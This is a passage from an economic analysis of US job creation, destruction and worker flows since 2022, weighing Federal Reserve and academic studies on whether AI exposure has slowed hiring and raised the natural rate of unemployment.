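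Net growth can't reliably identify a demand shortfall. If employers created 8 jobs and destroyed 11, employment would fall by 3, but excess reallocation would be 16. That could happen if firms using AI cut staff while other firms expanded at a healthy rate, but not fast enough to offset the cuts.

### What recessions used to look like

Davis and Haltiwanger followed about 160,000 American factories from 1972 to 1986. In an average year, factories added jobs equal to 9.2% of manufacturing employment and cut jobs equal to 11.3%. Manufacturing employment grew by 7% in 1973, but some factories still cut jobs equal to 6% of it. When employment fell by 10% in 1975, other factories added jobs equal to 7%. Over the whole period, 68% of new jobs still existed a year after they were created, and 81% of lost jobs had not come back a year after they were cut.

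Most of the movement took place within industries. Even with manufacturing divided into 450 industries, shifts between them accounted for only 12% of excess reallocation, so an index of dispersion across sectors leaves out most job movement. This omission matters less for unemployment than its size implies, because a machinist can probably move to another machine shop more easily than to a hospital.

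Total reallocation rose in recessions, but much of the rise reflected net job loss rather than more intense reallocation. The total was 17.3% of jobs in 1980 and 23.3% in the deep recession of 1975. Destruction in 1975 was 16.6% and creation was 6.7%, so excess reallocation, the part of the total beyond the net change in jobs, was 13.4%. In 1980 the two flows were 10.2% and 7.1%, so excess reallocation was 14.2%. Total reallocation was higher in 1975 only because the net loss of jobs was much larger.

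Davis and Haltiwanger showed that the rise in total reallocation went beyond the effect Abraham and Katz described, in which cyclical industries shrink while others hold steady. Even within industries, factories' growth rates spread out more in recessions. This pattern was strong among older and larger factories and those belonging to multi-plant firms, and absent among young and small ones.

In those years, manufacturing employment fell in recessions mainly because job destruction jumped. The economist Christopher Foote argued in 1998 that this pattern might be peculiar to shrinking industries. An employer in long-term decline usually has more staff than it wants, so it responds to bad news by cutting jobs, whereas a growing employer can postpone hiring. Later research found large cyclical swings in job destruction outside manufacturing too.

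The pattern changed after the 1980s. Employment recovered slowly from the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 because employers were still creating few jobs well after the worst layoffs had ended. In *Reallocation in the Great Recession* (2016), Lucia Foster, Cheryl Grim and Haltiwanger found that job creation fell so sharply in 2007–09 that total reallocation declined. They also found that reallocation raised productivity less than in earlier recessions. A forecaster who waits for a surge in job destruction before diagnosing a demand shortfall could therefore miss one that mainly reduces hiring.

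### The long decline in job movement

Job reallocation has declined in every US sector since 2000, according to a paper by Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda that DeLong (2018) discusses in *Should-Read*. The paper finds that productivity differences between businesses in the same industry widened, which counts against the explanation that businesses' fortunes had become more alike, leaving less reason to move jobs between them. Instead, employers became less responsive to those differences. Among young high-tech firms, employment responded to productivity only half to two-thirds as strongly as at its peak in the 1990s.

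DeLong objected that the years after 2000 include the 2008–09 recession while the earlier years contain nothing like it, and said he couldn't tell how this affected the result. The recession might account for some of the decline, but reallocation has not returned to its earlier pace. In the Bureau's figures, total reallocation fell from an average of 12.1% of private jobs a quarter in 2016 to 11.0% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest in that period.

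If firms' hiring responds less to productivity than it did in the 1990s, a firm that AI makes more productive would add fewer workers than it would have then. Displaced workers would wait longer for new jobs, even if AI moved demand between firms just as earlier technologies did.

### Separating reallocation shocks from aggregate shocks

Davis and Haltiwanger also tried to estimate how much of the change in employment came from reallocation. An aggregate shock, such as a fall in total spending, makes most employers want fewer workers, so job creation falls and job destruction rises. A reallocation shock (they call it "allocative") changes which employers want workers, so destruction rises and, eventually, so does creation.

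The difficulty is that several combinations of shocks can produce the same data. Suppose creation falls by 1 job per 100 and destruction rises by 3, so employers end up with 4 fewer jobs than usual. Here are two ways to divide up the loss:

- Suppose weak spending raises destruction by as much as it lowers creation, and reallocation raises only destruction at first. Weak spending then accounts for the 1 lost job in creation and 1 in destruction, and reallocation accounts for the other 2.
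- Suppose instead that weak spending raises destruction by three jobs for every one it takes off creation, perhaps because employers put off layoffs until business turns bad and then make many at once. Weak spending then accounts for all 4.

Davis and Haltiwanger applied this kind of reasoning to postwar manufacturing in *On the Driving Forces behind Cyclical Movements in Employment and Job Reallocation*. They found that reallocation shocks caused most of the cyclical changes in reallocation, but that the share of employment fluctuations these shocks explained varied greatly with the assumptions. This was a retreat from their conclusion in *Gross Job Creation and Destruction* (1990) that reallocation was also a major cause of changes in net employment.

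In the factory data for 1972 to 1986, net job growth and total reallocation had a correlation of −0.57. This rules out the most convenient case, in which aggregate shocks move job creation and destruction by equal and opposite amounts, reallocation shocks raise both equally, and the two kinds of shock are unrelated. Net growth would then depend only on aggregate shocks and total reallocation only on reallocation shocks, so the two series would be uncorrelated. The correlation therefore implies that aggregate shocks do more than shift every employer's growth by the same amount, that reallocation reduces employment in the short run, or both.

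The working-paper version added data on oil prices and monetary policy. Monetary shocks affected job flows as an aggregate shock should, while oil shocks had a mixture of effects. AI may resemble oil because it can change both which firms want workers and how much people spend. If so, job flows can show that reallocation has sped up, but not how many of the lost jobs it explains.

### Asking firms what they expect

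Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Davis proposed a measure of job reallocation that can be calculated before the jobs move. Their 2020 paper *COVID-19 Is Also a Reallocation Shock* uses the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed and university researchers ask executives each month what they expect their own firms' employment to be a year ahead. The calculation is the same as for past job flows, but uses each firm's forecast growth instead of its actual growth.

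For example, if one firm expects to grow by 6% and another of the same size expects to shrink by 4%, the average absolute change is 5% and net growth is 1%, so expected excess reallocation is 4%. If both expect to shrink by 4%, expected excess reallocation is zero. A slump that hits every firm equally therefore doesn't count as reallocation, although one that hits firms unequally does.

Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that expected excess job reallocation in April 2020 was 2.4 times its pre-pandemic average. They estimated that employers made three new hires for every ten layoffs the pandemic caused, and that 42% of recent layoffs would be permanent. In a later version, they put the permanent share at one-third or more.

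Actual reallocation rose much less than the forecasts might suggest. In the quarterly data, excess reallocation averaged 11.4% of private jobs in 2019, 11.0% in the year from April 2020, and 11.6% over 2021 and 2022. The comparison is imperfect because firms can foresee only a small part of the changes they will make, so a large proportional rise in the expected rate may correspond to a modest rise in the actual one. The quarterly data also include many short-lived ups and downs that a one-year forecast leaves out. Still, the 2.4 did not mean that job reallocation would more than double.

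Their forecast about remote work held up better. In the later version they predicted that full days worked from home would triple from 5% of all working days to more than 15%, and their surveys since then have put the share at roughly a quarter. Most people who switched to remote work kept the same job at the same employer, so a very large change in work hardly appeared in job flows. AI could also change work a great deal with little effect on job flows.

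Firms' forecasts of their employment would be useful for studying AI because they can show planned cuts before anyone loses a job. But if executives overestimate what AI will do, their forecasts will be wrong too, and a survey can't include firms that don't exist yet, which may be the ones that hire the displaced workers.

### US job flows since 2022

The latest job-flow data available in early December 2026 cover the quarter that ended in March. The table includes only first quarters because job destruction is regularly lower in the first quarter than in the second, even after seasonal adjustment.

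| First quarter | Creation | Destruction | Net change in private jobs | Excess reallocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 5.9% | 5.6% | +472,000 | 11.2% |
| 2022 | 6.7% | 5.5% | +1,559,000 | 11.0% |
| 2023 | 6.3% | 5.5% | +1,031,000 | 11.0% |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 5.5% | +563,000 | 11.0% |
| 2025 | 5.7% | 5.5% | +262,000 | 11.0% |
| 2026 | 5.5% | 5.5% | +88,000 | 11.0% |

The destruction rate was the same in every first quarter from 2022 to 2026, while the creation rate fell each year, so the slowdown in job growth came almost entirely from employers adding fewer jobs. The labor market moved from churn with growth toward a freeze, and by early 2026 both flows were only slightly larger than in the hypothetical freeze. If AI had been moving many jobs between employers, both rates should have risen. If AI had destroyed jobs at some employers before others created new ones, the excess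 measure would have missed it, but the destruction rate would have risen, and it did not.

The differences between sectors are consistent with the investment boom. Construction companies created jobs at a rate of 8.6% in the first quarter of 2026 and destroyed them at 7.2%, for a net gain of 112,000, after net losses in the second and third quarters of 2025. Service industries as a whole lost 8,000 jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees added 255,000 jobs, while those with fewer than 50 lost 67,000. One quarter is weak evidence, but these figures don't fit the idea that AI layoffs at big companies were driving the slowdown.

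JOLTS is more recent and covers hires and separations. Davis and Haltiwanger explain that these are larger than job flows because employers also replace people who leave for reasons such as health, schooling, child rearing or retirement. In their factory study, they estimated that job reallocation accounted for 35% to 56% of the people who changed employer or moved in or out of work over a year.

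In early 2023, monthly hires equaled about 4% of jobs, and about 2.5% of workers quit each month. By October 2025, the hiring rate had fallen to 3.2% and the quits rate to 1.8%, according to investingLive's *JOLTS October job openings 7.600M vs 7.150M estimate* (2025). The layoff rate that month was 1.2%, according to NACS's *U.S. Job Openings Increased Marginally in October* (2025). Figures for later months come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. All numbers in the table are first estimates, in millions.

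| Month | Hires | Quits | Layoffs and discharges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| December 2025 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| July 2026 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| October 2026 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Hiring and quits rose slightly over the year and layoffs fell, as one would expect in a modest recovery in demand. By October 2026 the hiring rate was 3.4% and the layoff rate 1.0%.

First estimates of job openings can be misleading. The Bureau originally reported 7.67 million openings for October 2025. Its first estimate for October 2026, 7.739 million, was 569,000 higher than a year earlier, which implies that it has since cut the 2025 figure to 7.17 million. Data from autumn 2025 were unusually poor. ZipRecruiter's *October Job Openings Rise, Hinting at a Labor Market Rebound* explains that a government shutdown canceled the September release and that the September estimates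 published later used only partial data.

Hiring has fallen since early 2023 partly because fewer workers are quitting, which leaves employers with fewer departures to replace. Between early 2023 and October 2026, the quits rate fell by about 0.4 percentage points and the hiring rate by about 0.6. If employers used to replace everyone who quit, the drop in quits would explain about two-thirds of the drop in hiring.

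### Low hiring, low firing

Economists and journalists often call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market. Marketplace's *What a "little changed" job market looks like from a recruiting perspective* (2026) reports that recruiters find so little movement very unusual. In the benign reading, firms are keeping their staff, workers are content to stay, and unemployment has merely drifted up from an unusually low level to a normal one. Irwin took the October figures to confirm that the job market was resilient.

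In May 2026, Cheremukhin and Rincker of the Dallas Fed challenged this reading in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*. They argue that the labor market is closer to "hire-less, fire-more" for people without jobs, while people who already have jobs are doing fairly well.

Cheremukhin and Rincker first argue that the normal firing rate should fall over time, because an older workforce changes jobs less often and the economy has become less dynamic. If the normal rate had fallen from 1.3% a month to 0.9%, for instance, a rate of 1.0% would be low by past standards but high for today. They find that firing is above both its estimated trend and its pre-pandemic level, while hiring from unemployment is below both. They admit that such trends are hard to estimate precisely, and a somewhat flatter trend would make the gap smaller.

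They then simulate the unemployment rate with one influence switched off at a time. Unemployment rose by 0.83 points between December 2023 and November 2025, to 4.54%. More firing alone would have raised it by 0.40 points and less hiring alone by 0.49, while new entrants to the labor force and job switching had almost no effect. This even split is only approximate. For January 2025, firing and hiring together raise unemployment by 0.75 points in their simulation, nearly twice the actual rise of 0.39, even though they say nothing else mattered much.

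They attribute the divide to a weakening of the chain that connects people with jobs to people without them. Suppose a senior accountant leaves firm A for a new job at firm B. Firm A hires a replacement from firm C, and firm C fills its vacancy with an unemployed graduate. Her move has taken one person out of unemployment. If firm A doesn't replace her, the chain stops there. Job-flow data would then show one job created and one destroyed, but no unemployed person would have found work.

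Cheremukhin and Rincker estimate how strongly changes in job switching affect the unemployment rate a few months later. The link worked well in the 2010s but broke down during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has broken down again recently. They suggest three possible reasons:

- AI and automation mean that new vacancies require skills the unemployed do not have.
- Firms that hired too many people in 2022 are shrinking by not replacing those who leave.
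- Nervous employers prefer to pay more for experienced people who already have a job.

The explanations have different policy implications. The skills explanation describes reallocation, which lower interest rates would do little about. If employers are simply nervous, cheaper credit might help. If firms hired too many people in 2022, they will eventually finish shrinking. The researchers do not test which explanation is right. The comparison with the 1990s is also less worrying than it sounds. Unemployment fell to about 4% at the end of that boom, so a weak link between job switching and unemployment can coexist with a very good market for job seekers.

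Later data have not supported the article's view that unemployment was still under upward pressure. Unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, and monthly layoffs were 324,000 lower in October 2026 than a year before. The shrinking labor force explains some of the fall in unemployment but not the fall in layoffs. The article's warning about vulnerability still stands, since anyone who lost a job in late 2026 faced slow hiring. The job-finding rate of unemployed people is a better test of that vulnerability than any job-flow measure.

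The benign reading also relies too heavily on layoffs as a measure of job destruction. With 2.1% of workers quitting each month, a firm that replaces nobody will shrink by more than a fifth in a year without dismissing anyone. A company could therefore use AI to cut a large department without layoffs. Job-flow data would include those cuts in job destruction, so the flat destruction rate is more reassuring than the low layoff rate.

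### What job flows leave out

Job-flow data record only how many people each workplace employs. If a bank replaces ten bookkeepers with ten software engineers, the data show no jobs created or destroyed, even though ten people are out of work. Davis and Haltiwanger acknowledge this when they describe their figures as lower bounds. The data also omit jobs that appear and disappear between the Bureau's two employment counts.

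The Bureau's figures exclude self-employed people, so when a publisher stops using freelance translators, the data show no job destruction. If the translators work for an agency, the jobs disappear from the agency's payroll and the publisher's employment does not change. An analyst who linked job destruction to employers' own AI adoption would then blame the wrong firm or find no effect.

The data also cannot show jobs that a firm would have created without AI. A company that doubles its sales with the same staff counts as neither growing nor shrinking. The effect may be larger at new businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, 323,000 new workplaces opened with 949,000 jobs, or about three each. If AI let each of them start with one person fewer, job creation would be lower by roughly 0.24% of private employment every quarter. That is about a fifth of the decline in the first-quarter creation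 rate between 2022 and 2026, and it would happen without any layoffs. The figures also exclude workplaces with no staff, so they miss founders who use AI to run a business alone.

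## Worker flows into and out of unemployment, by AI exposure

Unlike job-flow data, the household survey can show who moves into and out of work, because it interviews the same people for several months in a row. If a bookkeeper says in March that she is looking for work and in April that she has a job, economists count one move from unemployment to employment. They can compare how often such moves happen among people whose work is more or less exposed to AI.

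An ordinary fall in spending makes it harder for nearly everyone to find work, whereas software that enters invoices should mainly hurt bookkeepers. If job finding falls by similar amounts in all groups, aggregate conditions are the likely cause, but a structural cause is likelier if it falls mostly among workers exposed to AI. Some groups are more sensitive to the business cycle than others, which is also a problem for Lilien's index, so the comparison requires a rough idea of how each group fares in a normal slump.

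### Who is taking longer to leave unemployment

In August 2026 Katarína Borovičková and Claudia Macaluso, economists at the Richmond Fed, published three linked articles on this question. The first, *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), covers people unemployed for 27 weeks or more, whose share of the unemployed had been rising. Borovičková and Macaluso trace almost all of the rise to slower exits from unemployment. Layoffs stayed low, unlike in the 2007–09 recession, when heavy layoffs and weak hiring both contributed to the rise in long-term unemployment. The job-finding rate fell most for people already out of work for 27 weeks, widening the gap between their rate and that of the newly unemployed, which had previously happened only in recessions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since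 August 2025.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) sorts people by work history. "Primary" workers, about 55% of the population, almost always have a job. "Secondary" workers, about 14%, move in and out of work often and make up most of the unemployed. "Tertiary" workers, about 31%, spend most of their time outside the labor force. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for primary workers and by 2 points for secondary workers.

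Some of that difference is normal. In the Great Recession the rate fell by 19 points for primary workers and 10 for secondary workers. At that ratio, if the rate fell 2 points for secondary workers, it would fall about 4 points for primary workers, which leaves 9 of the 13 points unexplained.

Among primary workers, those from more and less exposed occupations used to leave unemployment at rates that moved closely together, but since 2023 the rate for the more exposed has fallen behind. Borovičková and Macaluso think AI explains this gap. They found one earlier gap, in the early 2000s, which they attribute to the spread of personal computers. But that gap also coincided with the dot-com bust, when technology companies cut staff because investors and customers had pulled back. A gap can open because the industries that employ more exposed workers are in a slump, even if no machine has taken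 over their tasks.

### How much each group contributed

In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), the third article, Borovičková and Macaluso work out how much of the fall in exits came from each group. They split primary and secondary workers at the median AI exposure score, which makes five groups once tertiary workers are included. The Richmond Fed's *Appendix* (2026) gives the formula. Let *e* be the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month, and let *w*ᵍ be the share of the unemployed who belong to group *g*. Between a starting month 0 and a later month *t*, the exit rate changes by

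*e*ₜ − *e*₀ = Σ (*e*ₜᵍ − *e*₀ᵍ) *w̄*ᵍ + Σ (*w*ₜᵍ − *w*₀ᵍ) *ē*ᵍ,

where a bar marks the average of the two months. The first sum is the change in exit rates within groups, and the second is the effect of a changing mix of unemployed people.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 unemployed people come from exposed occupations and the other 80 from less exposed ones, and that 40% of each group leave unemployment every month. If the exit rate then falls to 30% for the exposed group and 37% for the less exposed group, the overall rate drops by 4.4 points. The exposed group contributes 2.0 points (20% of 10) and the less exposed group contributes 2.4 (80% of 3). The less exposed group therefore accounts for more than half of the decline, even though its own exit rate fell much less.

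From July 2023 to March 2026, less exposed primary and secondary workers together accounted for about half of the decline, and less exposed secondary workers contributed the most of any group. Highly exposed primary workers had the steepest fall in their own rate, but few of them are unemployed at any time. Highly exposed workers as a whole accounted for at most about a third of the decline. Changes in the mix of workers accounted for less than 3%, so tertiary workers make up most of the rest. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that retraining people from exposed occupations would help an important group but would not address most of the decline.

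The one-third share is not an estimate of AI's effect. In the example, the exposed group contributes 45% of the overall decline, but 3 points of its 10-point drop match the drop among everyone else. If those 3 points have nothing to do with AI, only the other 7 count as structural, and they account for 1.4 points of the 4.4-point overall decline, or 32%. By the same reasoning, the part of the actual decline that was specific to highly exposed workers was probably smaller than a third.

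### What the Richmond calculation takes for granted

People leave unemployment by finding a job or by giving up the search, so the exit rate can fall because fewer people give up, even if hiring doesn't change. Borovičková and Macaluso report that both kinds of exit have declined since 2023. Less exposed workers account for half of the decline in exits, but probably for a smaller share of the decline in hiring. Their job-finding rates, especially those of secondary workers, fell only a little, and they are generally more likely than more exposed workers to stop looking.

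The exposure score also predates ChatGPT. It comes from a paper by Michael Webb that compares the tasks in each occupation with the wording of AI patents. Programmers, financial analysts and engineers score high, while construction workers and personal care aides score low. In the Richmond Fed interview *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), Macaluso called such measures "somewhat theoretical" because nobody has observed workers handing over the tasks. If the score places some occupations that language models affect below the median, any decline in those occupations counts toward the less exposed half. The median split also treats half of all workers as highly exposed, including many whose work AI has barely affected. Both errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

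The weakest assumption is that movements common to all groups come from aggregate conditions, because AI can cause common movements too. A dismissed bookkeeper who applies for work at a café makes it harder for an unemployed waiter to get the job, and the café may also be hiring fewer people because its customers include other dismissed bookkeepers. The opposite error is possible when data center construction makes it easier for electricians to find work, which widens the gap between exposed and less exposed workers without making anyone's search harder. Comparing groups is therefore a good way to detect problems in exposed occupations, but a much less reliable way to divide the total into an AI part and an aggregate part.

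### Exposed jobs in industries that use AI

Ahn and Carollo use the same household survey, but with an exposure score designed for language models. The score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that workers could do in half the time, without loss of quality, by using a language model or software built on one. They assign people the score for their occupation. The unemployment and flow figures in the table are averages from 2012 to May 2026, and the last column covers the end of 2022 to May 2026.

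| Share of tasks exposed | Typical jobs | Share of labor force | Average unemployment | Job-finding rate | Separation rate | Rise in unemployment, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25% | Cashiers, cooks | 34% | 7.6% | 27.7% | 2.0% | 0.4 |
| 25–50% | Nurses, truck drivers | 43% | 3.4% | 27.3% | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| 50–75% | Accountants, receptionists | 19% | 3.9% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 0.6 |
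| 75% or more | Programmers, bookkeepers | 4% | 3.7% | 24.4% | 0.8% | 1.4 |

People in the most exposed jobs usually have low unemployment because they seldom lose their jobs, though when they do, they take longer than cooks to find new ones. Their unemployment rate also normally changes less over the business cycle, so a general slowdown should have hit the least exposed group hardest. The opposite happened, which is better evidence of a structural cause than a gap between groups alone would be.

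The effect on the national rate is still small because the most exposed group is 4% of the labor force. Weighted by size, the four groups' increases add up to 0.48 points. If the rate had risen by 0.4 points in all four groups, the total would have been 0.40, so the extra increase among exposed workers added about 0.08 points.

The national unemployment rate rose by 0.7 points over the period. Ahn and Carollo attribute about 0.2 points of this to unemployed people with no usable occupation on record, nearly all of them new to the labor force. In one version of the analysis, they give these people the average exposure scores of others with similar age and education who had worked very little. The increase in the least exposed group then becomes 0.9 points instead of 0.4, which roughly halves its gap with the most exposed group. The survey can't distinguish newcomers who might have become programmers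 if firms had been hiring them from those who would not have.

Their second measure is AI adoption, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. They average this by industry, because the people who install an AI system often have different occupations from the people it replaces. A bank might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that does the work of its customer service staff. The measure wrongly counts some advertisements that mention AI only to say that the employer uses it to screen applications, but businesses in high-scoring industries also report more AI use in a Census Bureau survey.

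Dividing workers by both AI exposure and their industry's AI adoption gives a sharper test than exposure alone. Accountants and hospital nurses both count as highly exposed, but accounting firms had adopted AI much more than hospitals. Unemployment rose by just under one percentage point in the high-exposure, high-adoption group, which is about 24% of the labor force. It rose by about half a point among exposed workers in low-adoption industries, and by 0.4 points among workers low on both measures. The difference between the two exposed groups suggests that employers' use of AI matters, not only what AI could do in theory. But the test is only suggestive, because high-adoption industries such as computer services and banking also differ from hospitals in other ways, including how much they depend on interest rates.

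### Slower hiring, not more layoffs

Unemployment rose in the high-exposure, high-adoption group mainly because the job-finding rate fell steadily after 2022. Separations edged up among exposed workers in 2025 and 2026, but Ahn and Carollo found no pronounced difference between the groups. Exposed workers also switched employers less often. Overall job switching began to recover in the second half of 2025 but kept falling for the most exposed group.

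Among people who stayed with their employer, the share whose duties had changed since the previous month rose faster from 2025 in the most exposed occupations. Firms seem to have been reorganizing exposed work more than dismissing the people who did it. Since 2023, workers in more exposed occupations have also lost about half the advantage in raises they had over other workers before language models.

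One finding appears to contradict this. Between 2022 and 2025–26, the share of permanently laid-off job seekers who came from the high-exposure, high-adoption group rose by 7.6 points, and the shift was especially large among college graduates aged 55 to 64. Ahn and Carollo interpret this as a sign of more job loss among people close to retirement. But the share is based on people who are still looking for work, so it can also rise if people in that group take longer to find jobs. If two programmers a month lose their jobs and each takes six months to find another instead of three, the number looking doubles from six to twelve with no increase in layoffs.

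Market tightness has largely returned to its pre-pandemic level for less exposed workers, but not for highly exposed ones. To calculate tightness by occupation, Ahn and Carollo divide each industry's official openings among occupations in proportion to online advertisements, and divide the unemployed according to the occupations that unemployed people have recently entered. Dividing the unemployed this way partly avoids a limitation of the survey, which records only a person's last job. But if firms stop hiring unemployed people as programmers, the method counts fewer people as looking for programming jobs, and the programmer market looks tighter than it is. The true shortfall in tightness for highly exposed workers could therefore be larger, although counting job seekers by the survey's own occupation records gave essentially the same result.

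### From hiring chances to the natural rate

Ahn and Carollo then checked whether exposed workers were still at a disadvantage after controlling for age, sex, education and labor market tightness in their occupation. Using about 44,000 monthly observations of unemployed people since 2023, they estimated each person's chance of having a job a month later, which they call a "hirability index". That chance was 7.7 percentage points lower for people from high-exposure jobs in high-adoption industries than for similar people low on both measures. For people from high-exposure jobs in low-adoption industries, the disadvantage was 2.3 points.

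The estimate mentioned earlier, that language models had raised structural unemployment by 0.1 to 0.15 points, comes from the spread of this index across the unemployed. The spread, measured by the standard deviation, was flat until 2023 and then increased, but without the AI terms it hardly changed. Ahn and Carollo attribute a widening of 0.8 points since November 2022 to language models. Building on Jackman and Roper's model of mismatch, they convert it into unemployment with the formula

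Δ*SU* ≈ [*u* / (α *f* √(2π))] × Δ*σ*,

where *SU* is the structural unemployment rate, *σ* is the standard deviation of the index, and α is the exponent from the matching function. With unemployment *u* at 4%, the job-finding rate *f* at 30% and α at 0.3, structural unemployment rises by 0.14 points. With α at 0.5, it rises by 0.09.

The size of the widening deserves some doubt. Ahn and Carollo estimate the effects of exposure and adoption from data since 2023 and apply them to every year back to 2012. Each occupation's exposure score stays fixed, so the spread can grow only if adoption scores move apart or the mix of unemployed people changes. Most of the widening probably comes from the rapid growth of AI terms in job advertisements during 2024 and 2025. Ahn and Carollo assume that this growth lowers hiring chances as much as existing differences between industries do. But some of those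 differences are older than language models, since highly skilled people have always taken longer to find suitable jobs.

The conversion is also doubtful, because the formula assumes that workers who are less likely to be hired face fewer vacancies. Exposed workers have lower job-finding rates, yet Ahn and Carollo find more vacancies per job seeker in these workers' markets. They attribute the contrast to lower matching efficiency. A specialist's longer search is not mismatch in Jackman and Roper's sense. The changes since 2022 fit the formula better than the levels do, because job-finding rates and vacancies per job seeker both fell for exposed workers.

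Their other method avoids the index. For each of the four exposure-and-adoption groups, they separate the slow-moving trend in the monthly separation and job-finding rates from temporary swings. They then put the trend values into the steady-state formula and combine the groups according to their shares of the labor force. On this estimate, the natural rate had risen by about 0.2 points since the end of 2022. To see where the increase came from, they recalculated it with one or more groups frozen at their December 2022 values:

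| Group | Contribution to the rise in the natural rate |
| --- | --- |
| High exposure, high adoption | 0.12 points |
| High exposure, low adoption | 0.05 points |
| Low exposure, low adoption | 0.05 points |
| Low exposure, high adoption | close to zero |

The 0.05 points from the low-exposure, low-adoption group probably have little to do with AI. Ahn and Carollo suggest immigration or supply shocks as possible causes. That leaves 0.17 points for exposed workers, about a quarter of the 0.7-point rise in unemployment.

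This method depends on separating trend from cycle correctly. Ahn and Carollo set the length of the cycle at three years, and hiring had been weakening for nearly that long before it began to recover. If a temporary slump outlasts the assumed cycle, the model will treat part of it as a permanent change. Their estimates for each group also have wide ranges of uncertainty, and they say their results point to an upward *risk* to the natural rate.

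A rough calculation from other work gives a similar number. Cheremukhin and Rincker estimated that weaker hiring alone raised unemployment by 0.49 points between December 2023 and November 2025. If highly exposed workers account for at most a third of that, as in the Richmond decomposition, they added at most about 0.16 points. All of these studies use the same household survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Even so, they make it unlikely that AI had raised the natural rate by as much as half a point by early 2026. An increase of 0.1 to 0.2 points would hardly affect an interest-rate decision, because officials' estimates of the natural rate are uncertain by more than that.

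The effect could become much larger. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, describe a model in which AI learns from the workers who use it, makes them more productive, and eventually replaces them if they and their employers cannot agree on a new wage. The model has three possible long-run outcomes: firms do not use AI, they use some of it and unemployment is higher, or AI keeps improving and brings lasting growth with little effect on employment. A small increase in the natural rate so far does not show which of these the economy is heading toward.

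### The recovery of early 2026

The disadvantage of exposed workers began to shrink in the first half of 2026, when job finding, job switching and market tightness all recovered somewhat for the high-exposure, high-adoption group. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. A firm that doesn't know whether software will soon do a junior analyst's work has a reason to delay hiring one, and some firms stop waiting once they have tried the software. Ahn and Carollo do not measure uncertainty directly, so this explanation is a conjecture.

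The recovery is hard to explain if AI is steadily replacing exposed workers, because AI improved and spread throughout the period. It fits better with a temporary hiring freeze, or with AI-using firms having started to expand. The trend in job finding may therefore turn out to be higher than Ahn and Carollo estimated, which would lower their figure for the natural rate. Their data stop in May. In September, Berger (2026) judged in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the wider labor market recovery had regained some momentum after a pause of a few months, but this is weak evidence about exposed workers in particular.

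### Young people who never get the first job

Two other Fed studies agree that layoffs are not the problem but disagree about where hiring has weakened. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Cleveland Fed, November 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers, because the unemployed take longer to find jobs. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Dallas Fed, January) found that unemployed young people in the most exposed group were finding jobs at rates similar to everyone else's. It found that hiring had weakened among people moving straight into a job from outside the labor force, such as students who start work after graduating.

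Among young people entering the labor force, the share who found work in the most exposed occupations in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023, while the share for the least exposed occupations held steady. Atkinson and Yamco checked earlier business cycles and concluded that this was not a typical cyclical pattern.

Both findings can be true because, as Pilossoph points out, the survey records an unemployed person's last job. Suppose a computer science graduate who worked in a café during her studies cannot find a programming job. If she keeps looking, the survey counts her as an unemployed café worker, and the unemployment rate for programmers does not change. If she goes back to university instead, the survey doesn't count her as unemployed. But it does count a programmer with two years' experience who loses his job and searches for eight months as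 an unemployed programmer. Kaymak's measure would therefore capture only the programmer, and the Dallas measure of entrants would capture only the graduate. For this reason, Atkinson and Yamco avoid using the occupations of the unemployed to identify exposure.

The Richmond economists set new entrants aside because their job-finding rate had fallen only modestly. But that rate covers only entrants who were already unemployed, so it misses any decline in the number who go straight from school to work.

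How broadly each study defines its most exposed group probably matters too. Atkinson and Yamco use the top third of workers, including retail supervisors and secretaries. Ahn and Carollo use the same kind of exposure score, but their most exposed group is only 4% of the labor force. If they had used the top third, the 1.4-point rise in unemployment would have become roughly 0.6 points. Sampling noise can easily hide a difference that small in a sample of people aged 20 to 24. The Dallas data also end in September 2025, more than a year before Kaymak's article appeared.

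Broad categories might also explain why the Budget Lab's 2026 updates found that people from highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed longer, which seems to contradict Kaymak. How long current job seekers have been out of work also changes slowly when hiring changes, because it depends on when they lost their jobs.

Atkinson and Yamco estimate the most that young people's failure to find first jobs could have raised unemployment. The share of young people employed in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labor force, so if everyone behind that 0.9-point decline had become unemployed, the national rate would be about 0.1 points higher. They also warn that another factor correlated with exposure, such as education, could have caused the decline. Using payroll records, *Canaries in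 the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a larger gap for a similar age group, with a 16% relative fall in employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

By September the Dallas Fed was more confident that AI was involved. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, writes that generative AI appears to have reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

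If many graduates were failing to get first jobs, their unemployment rate should be rising, whatever occupation the survey assigns them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are searching for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but are not looking added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

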